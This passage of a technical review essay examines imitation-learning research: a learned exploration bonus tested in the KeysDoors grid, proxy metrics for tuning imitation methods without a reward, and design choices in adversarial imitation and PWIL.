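Hussenot and colleagues tested the bonus in KeysDoors, a five-by-five grid with five keys and five doors. One key opens one door, and nothing in the image shows which. The agent can move in four directions, take a key, open a door or wait. Using the right key in the right door earns 100 and ends the episode. Waiting earns 0 and every other action earns −1, so an agent that hasn't yet found the reward of 100 does best by waiting.

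The demonstrator is a script that tries the leftmost key on each door from left to right, then does the same with the next key. Once it finds the right pair, it takes that key straight to that door five times in a row. The bonus networks learned from 200 layouts with 10 demonstrations each, and the tests used 20 new layouts. Each column holds one key and one door on different squares, which allows 20 arrangements per column. With 25 possible key-door pairs, there are 80 million layouts before counting the agent's starting square, so the networks can't have memorised the test layouts. The paper gives a smaller count, which doesn't follow from its placement rule.

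Hussenot and colleagues ran scripted variations on the demonstrator and computed three bonuses along the same recordings. The table compares each behaviour's bonus with the demonstrator's:

| Behaviour | Learned bonus | Count-based | RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | lower | lower | higher |
| Same pairs in reversed or random order | lower | similar | similar |
| Drops the key on the way to the door | lower | similar | similar |
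| Stands still | much lower | close to zero | negative, but no lower on average |
| Waits on a tenth of the steps | lower | similar | similar |
| "Unsafe": tries to take a key at every move | lower | similar | similar |

The learned bonus is higher for the demonstrator in every row, in layouts that were not used in training. In the dropped-key case, this suggests that the network has learned something useful about the task, because the agent walks the same route and only the loss of the key makes the walk pointless. Hussenot and colleagues interpret a cluster of low bonus values as the steps after the key is dropped.

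Other rows are less surprising because the demonstrator never waits or tries to take a key from an empty square. Training pushed the bonus for such actions towards B_min, so a low value mainly shows that the network recognises them. The "unsafe" row doesn't establish that the network learned a safety constraint, since a pointless attempt to take a key also reduces the task's reward by 1.

These results also compare the bonus at individual steps, and the choice of c can distort such comparisons. Training several pairs of networks from different initial weights would have shown whether the rankings depend on those weights.

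### Training an agent with the bonus

In the last experiment, Q-learning agents had to solve 10 new layouts, with two runs on each. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values for every state and action and updates it after each step. All agents used epsilon-greedy exploration, taking a random action a tenth of the time. One group explored only this way, another also received the count-based bonus, and a third received the learned bonus instead. Hussenot and colleagues divided the learned bonus by the square root of the number of training steps so that the agent would eventually stop exploring. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a bonus that never fades can pull the final policy away from the best one.

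The agents without a bonus soon settled into waiting. Those with the learned bonus solved all 10 layouts, much faster than those with the count-based bonus. The count-based agents had one advantage, since their bonus used the true state of the grid while the learned bonus used images. Hussenot and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates for each method using the test layouts.

The learned bonus also drew on 2,000 demonstrations, while the other two methods used none. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations can greatly reduce searching, but not whether turning them into a bonus is the best way to use them. The obvious comparison is with the cloned policy, which Hussenot and colleagues had already trained as their first step, but they didn't report how well it solves new layouts.

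Shaping may also have affected the speed of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with different Q-values. An arbitrary c could therefore speed up or slow down learning, as a good or bad initial guess would. The equivalence is only approximate here because the bonus depends on history and fades over time.

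All the evidence comes from one small environment, with a scripted demonstrator and a learner that can list every state. The paper opens with human motives such as fun, style and safety, but has no human data. Hussenot and colleagues acknowledge that a larger test would need recordings of people exploring, which are costly to collect, and that almost none of the existing datasets suited their purpose.

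### Human play and language models

Some later researchers got their exploration bonuses from language models. *Motif* (2023) used NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. A language model compares pairs of messages, and its preferences train a reward for the agent. Llama 2 70B, for example, preferred a message announcing a staircase to "It's solid stone." This brings in human knowledge without anyone recording a game. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) learns such a reward while the agent plays. It left RND and two other novelty bonuses out of its comparison because earlier work had found they didn't help on the same NetHack tasks.

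*Behavioral Exploration* (2025) trains a policy directly on demonstrations, an approach that Hussenot and colleagues had rejected. The policy's inputs include the history and a setting for how widely to explore. The resulting agent seeks out places missing from its history and explores much more widely than an ordinary clone. Drift evidently doesn't always cause a history-dependent policy to fail, which makes it more important that *Show me the Way* lacks a comparison with cloning.

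Human recordings would raise a further problem, because people make mistakes and the model treats everything the demonstrator does as optimal. A person who keeps walking into a wall would teach the agent to seek out walls. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer (2025) drops the assumption of optimality and trains a model to predict the reward from behaviour of any quality. The method worked on simulated robotic manipulation tasks with many kinds of poor demonstrations.

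Suitable human data now exists. For *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) recorded adults and children playing Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or a visible score, and published the data. Adults explored better on each of the study's five measures than agents trained for a million steps on novelty-based rewards. Lidayan and colleagues note that only a few studies have used recordings of human exploration to guide agents. A bonus learned from these players would have to work in a much larger world than KeysDoors, and for people who explore in different ways. Some of the better players built on earlier achievements, while others preferred to make many separate discoveries.

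## How to tune and compare imitation methods when the reward is unknown

Researchers usually choose an imitation method's settings by training agents with many combinations and keeping the one that earns the most true reward. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) object that this reward isn't available in a real imitation problem. If it were, researchers could train the agent on it directly instead of using imitation.

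The argument has a gap, because a person who can't supply a reward at every step may still be able to judge whether a robot did its job. Choosing among 25 trained agents by watching 50 episodes of each takes 1,250 judgements, while training a single agent can take a million rewards. Hussenot and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to tasks where nobody can give such a judgement, where getting one costs too much, or where it might bias the choice. For those tasks they tested proxy metrics, which use only the demonstrations and the agent's behaviour.

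### Four proxy metrics

Action error is the mean squared difference between the agent's actions and the expert's on the states in the demonstrations. Measuring it doesn't require running the agent in the environment, so it can't show whether the agent would drift away from those states.

State divergence is the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and the states in the demonstrations. It ignores actions and uses a nearly optimal transport plan, whereas PWIL uses a greedy one. Hussenot and colleagues computed it with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which blurs the plan slightly to save time. Zhu and colleagues note that imitation methods built on Sinkhorn are sensitive to the amount of blur, which is itself a setting.

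The RND score reuses random network distillation and trains the predicting network on the expert's data. A large error on the agent's states means that the agent has gone where the expert did not. But an agent that stays in one place familiar from the expert's data would also score well.

Imitation return is the total reward the agent receives from the imitation method itself. This reward comes from the discriminator in adversarial imitation and from the matching in PWIL. Behavioural cloning has no such reward.

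### A hundred simulated practitioners

Hussenot and colleagues tested the metrics on five Gym locomotion tasks and four Adroit tasks, with behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL. For each method and task, they drew 100 random combinations of settings and trained an agent on each with five random seeds, for a total of 13,500 agents. The agents learned from 11 demonstrations on the locomotion tasks and 20 on Adroit, with five more held out for validation.

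They then simulated 100 practitioners for each method and task, 20 per seed. Each practitioner received 25 of the 100 combinations and picked the agent that scored best on a given metric. The researchers looked up the chosen agent's true return only after this selection.

State divergence worked best for all three methods. When the practitioners used it to choose the method as well as the settings, they roughly matched the demonstrator's return on both groups of tasks. The RND score did well on locomotion but not on Adroit. Imitation return was usually worse than even action error. In adversarial imitation, this is because every run trains its own discriminator, so a high score may come from a discriminator that scores everything highly rather than from good imitation.

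The good result for state divergence depends partly on being able to switch methods. Within any single method on Adroit, choosing agents by a proxy gave much lower returns than choosing them by the true reward. Published scores that rely on the true reward can therefore greatly overstate the returns a user would get without it. Some agents chosen by the true reward even beat the expert they were supposed to copy, which Hussenot and colleagues regard as an artefact of the selection.

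Early stopping means choosing an agent saved partway through training instead of the final one. With 20 evaluations per run, a practitioner has many more agents to choose from. Early stopping based on state divergence almost always helped on tasks that weren't already nearly solved, particularly for PWIL on Adroit. Holding back demonstrations for validation made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest using all of them for training.

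### Borrowing settings from another task

A practitioner could also tune a method on a task with a known reward and reuse the settings on the task of interest. The table averages the scores that Hussenot and colleagues published for individual pairs of tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. "Same task" means that the settings were chosen using the true return on the task being scored, and "another task" means that they were chosen using the true return on a different task from the same group.

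| Method | Locomotion, same task | Locomotion, another task | Adroit, same task | Adroit, another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial imitation | 1.08 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| PWIL | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Results for individual pairs of tasks could be far worse. With settings chosen on Hopper, adversarial imitation scored 0.06 on Humanoid, while PWIL reached 0.72. This supports the claim that PWIL is easier to tune, but only for locomotion. On Adroit, PWIL had the lowest scores and lost the largest share of its performance when the settings came from another task.

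Behavioural cloning settings transferred well from locomotion tasks to Adroit tasks, with those chosen on Ant scoring 1.01 on the door task. They transferred badly from Adroit to locomotion, where settings chosen on the door task scored 0.43 on Ant. The paper's text mistakenly states the reverse. Some of the drops in score in the table may be due to chance, since two runs with identical settings can end differently. Tuning on several other tasks helped, but even settings tuned on all the other tasks in a group did worse than settings chosen by state divergence on the task itself.

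DAC failed on Humanoid in the PWIL paper, but among these same scores, adversarial imitation reached 1.10 on Humanoid when its settings were chosen on that task. This version used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC, and complete demonstrations instead of thinned ones. Adversarial imitation can evidently solve Humanoid, but a practitioner who had tuned it on Hopper would not have found this out.

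### Why PWIL struggled with the robotic hand

PWIL's worst result was on relocate, where the hand must carry a ball to a target. Even with settings chosen by true return on that task, it scored 0.27, against 0.58 for adversarial imitation and 0.73 for behavioral cloning. On Adroit, PWIL's own reward was also a poor indicator of which of its agents were good. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that the greedy matching is the cause, because it may greatly overestimate the Wasserstein distance.

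Dadashi and colleagues found the bound close to the true distance, but they measured it on locomotion tasks and Reacher. Both findings could be right, because a hand that reaches, grasps and carries goes through each phase only once, unlike a running body, so a demonstrated state that the greedy matching uses up too early is missing later. Computing the greedy cost and the exact distance for the same Adroit episodes would test this directly.

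Another possible explanation is the scale of the reward. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* lets PWIL's constants α and β each vary between 0.5 and 10. With α = 10 and β = 0.5, an agent that is one standard deviation off in every value earns about 6 per step, while a perfect imitator with α = 5 earns 5. If the practitioners compared returns directly, they were partly choosing constants instead of behaviour. Hussenot and colleagues warn that the scale of imitation return often depends on the settings, but they don't connect this to PWIL's result.

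The other explanation is that PWIL matches each episode to all the demonstrations. In relocate, the ball and the target change position every time. With 20 demonstrations of equal length, only a twentieth of an episode's mass can be matched to the demonstration that most resembles it, and the rest must be matched to demonstrations with the ball elsewhere. Even a flawless episode would then have a high transport cost, under the optimal plan as well as the greedy one. This alone can't prevent learning, since PWIL learned to open a door whose position varied, but it would make the reward less informative.

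### Does a Wasserstein metric favour PWIL?

Choosing between methods by action error led to about the same returns as cloning, even where another method was better. Hussenot and colleagues think this is because cloning minimises that error. State divergence might favour PWIL in the same way, since PWIL minimises a bound on a closely related distance.

The Adroit results make a strong bias towards PWIL unlikely. PWIL averaged 0.83 there even with settings chosen by true return, so practitioners could hardly have matched the demonstrator if state divergence had repeatedly led them to choose PWIL. On locomotion, PWIL was as good as any other method, so a bias towards it would not show up in the returns. Bias is a more serious concern when researchers use a Wasserstein distance to rank methods, as the PWIL paper did in its comparison with DAC. A second measure that neither method optimises would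 make such a ranking more convincing.

### Half a million adversarial agents

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, asked which parts of an adversarial method make a difference. They built one program with more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents with random combinations of them. The agents were trained on ten tasks, counting an environment twice if it had both human and machine demonstrations. They compared the options for each choice by the score that only the top 5% of agents with each option exceeded. A practitioner has about an even chance of reaching that score in 13 random tries.

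One important choice is how to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. Let D be the probability it gives that a state-action pair came from the expert. In this notation, GAIL's reward is −ln(1 − D), which is always positive. Suppose a clumsy agent stays upright for 1,000 steps with D = 0.1, and a convincing one falls after 100 steps with D = 0.5. The clumsy agent earns about 105 and the convincing one about 69, so this reward can favor longer episodes over better imitation. The reward ln D is always negative, so it can favor shorter episodes instead.

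DAC corrects the bias with an explicit end state, also called the absorbing state. If the expert never falls, the discriminator learns to associate this state with the agent, so the reward there is low. Without the absorbing state, −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer, but this advantage disappeared when the state was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent imitation had come from the bias. The hyperparameter study included the absorbing state as an option for PWIL, whose reward has the same bias.

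Another group of choices keeps the discriminator from becoming too accurate, since one that has memorised the demonstrations gives the agent little useful feedback. Researchers had developed special techniques for this, such as penalising a discriminator whose output changes too steeply. Lionel Blondé and colleagues had concluded that this gradient penalty was necessary. Orsini and colleagues found that dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay (keeping the network's weights small), both standard in supervised learning, worked about as well. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, was slightly better overall. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, agents did very well without any of these.

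Orsini and colleagues also found that SAC, TD3 and D4PG performed similarly overall, which makes it less likely that DAC lost to PWIL merely because it ran on TD3. They did not test PWIL, however, so its results may still depend on the choice of algorithm. Mixing expert data into the agent's stored experience helped very little in their study, and on Humanoid even one expert step for every 256 of the agent's did significant harm. PWIL, by contrast, had benefited from adding expert data.

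Orsini and colleagues also found one set of choices that worked well on all ten tasks, except for the discriminator's learning rate and the scaling of the inputs, which they adjusted for each task. Adversarial imitation is therefore less fragile than its critics suggest, provided someone has already searched for good settings.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

Most of the demonstrations in this research come from trained programs. On two Adroit tasks, door and hammer, Orsini and colleagues could compare these with recordings of people, and several recommendations changed:

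| Choice | Better with machine demonstrations | Better with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's input | states and actions | states only |
| Reward | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's size | less important | small |
| Regularisation | less important | more important |

People pause to think, and they may act differently in the same situation. The human demonstrators also decided when the task was finished, while the agent always had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The agent may therefore have to make the same movement at a different speed, which could explain why the demonstrators' actions were unhelpful.

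The reward −ln(1 − D) corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a fixed maximum. The other reward in the table corresponds to a divergence that becomes infinite if the agent visits even one state the expert never visits. Orsini and colleagues suspect the bounded penalty is better when the agent cannot match the expert exactly.

They admit that two environments are too few for general conclusions, but they still warn in the abstract that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. The human and artificial demonstrations also differ in more than who produced them. Some of the human hammer recordings probably show failures, and the varying length of the recordings would cause trouble no matter who made them. The results are a good reason to test methods on human data, but they don't show which settings human data will generally require.

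The same caution applies to state divergence. Hussenot and colleagues used machine demonstrations throughout, including on Adroit. If a human demonstrator hesitates for two seconds before grasping a hammer, an agent that grasps it immediately will get a worse state divergence for being smoother.

### What researchers do in practice

All ten people who wrote *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* had also worked on the hyperparameter study. They still ranked their agents by true reward and kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations, although according to the hyperparameter study such thinning "has little justification from the practical point of view". Ranking by true reward is defensible here, because someone has to establish which designs work before others can borrow them. But anyone who uses the recommended settings is borrowing them, and in the group's own test borrowed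 settings did worse than settings chosen by state divergence. The thinning is harder to defend, particularly in a paper concerned with realistic demonstrations.

In October 2021, seven members of the group published *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2021), which uses human demonstrations to reduce an agent's options to a short list of plausible actions in each state. They cite the hyperparameter study for the point that success in imitation is ill-defined. They chose their own settings by success rate, using 1,000 random combinations for each environment.

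They did report state divergence alongside success. For reference, they also measured how far five of the 25 human recordings were from the other 20, which shows how much distance to expect between people doing the same task. Measured by state divergence, their agents came closer to the human recordings than GAIL or cloning on all four Adroit tasks. In another experiment, where agents learned from the true reward, some earned a higher return on the door task by slapping the handle and yanking it back. No demonstrator had opened the door that way, so return alone would have been a misleading measure of imitation.

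Outside comparisons also choose settings by the true reward. Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommended non-adversarial methods in their 2021 draft, which left out PWIL. The version they published in 2023 includes it and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Arulkumaran and Lillrank now ran every method on SAC, used complete demonstrations, and gave each method 30 tuning attempts to find one group of settings for all four bodies. These are the returns with five demonstrations:

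| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, with later improvements | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| PWIL | 3,168 | 10,776 | 3,530 | 3,679 |
| Behavioural cloning | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |

PWIL came close to GAIL on HalfCheetah and matched it on Hopper, but clearly lost on Ant and Walker2d. The version tested did not put expert data in the agent's replay buffer before training, which may partly explain these losses. In the PWIL paper's own ablation, leaving this data out significantly hurt performance on the same two tasks. With 25 demonstrations, PWIL caught up considerably on Ant, but on Walker2d even behavioural cloning beat it. GMMIL, the favourite in the draft, never scored above 1,400 on any task once it was adapted to learn from stored experience.

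Arulkumaran and Lillrank also noticed that the rewards GMMIL and two other methods gave their agents rose during training even though the agents were failing. This is independent evidence that imitation return is a poor criterion for choosing an agent.

In robot learning, *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) used the reward to choose both settings and checkpoints. It evaluated each agent ten times during training and scored each setting by the highest of the ten average rewards. Taking the best of ten noisy results favours methods whose performance fluctuates. A user without the reward also couldn't tell which checkpoint to keep.

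*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) presents a method for learning from good and bad recordings, and lists the values of its two main settings for each of 18 datasets. On the relocate task, the weight that balances good against bad examples is 0.4 for one dataset and 0.8 for another, and the other setting is 30 for the first and 3 for the second. Someone with a new task would have to find such values without a published list.
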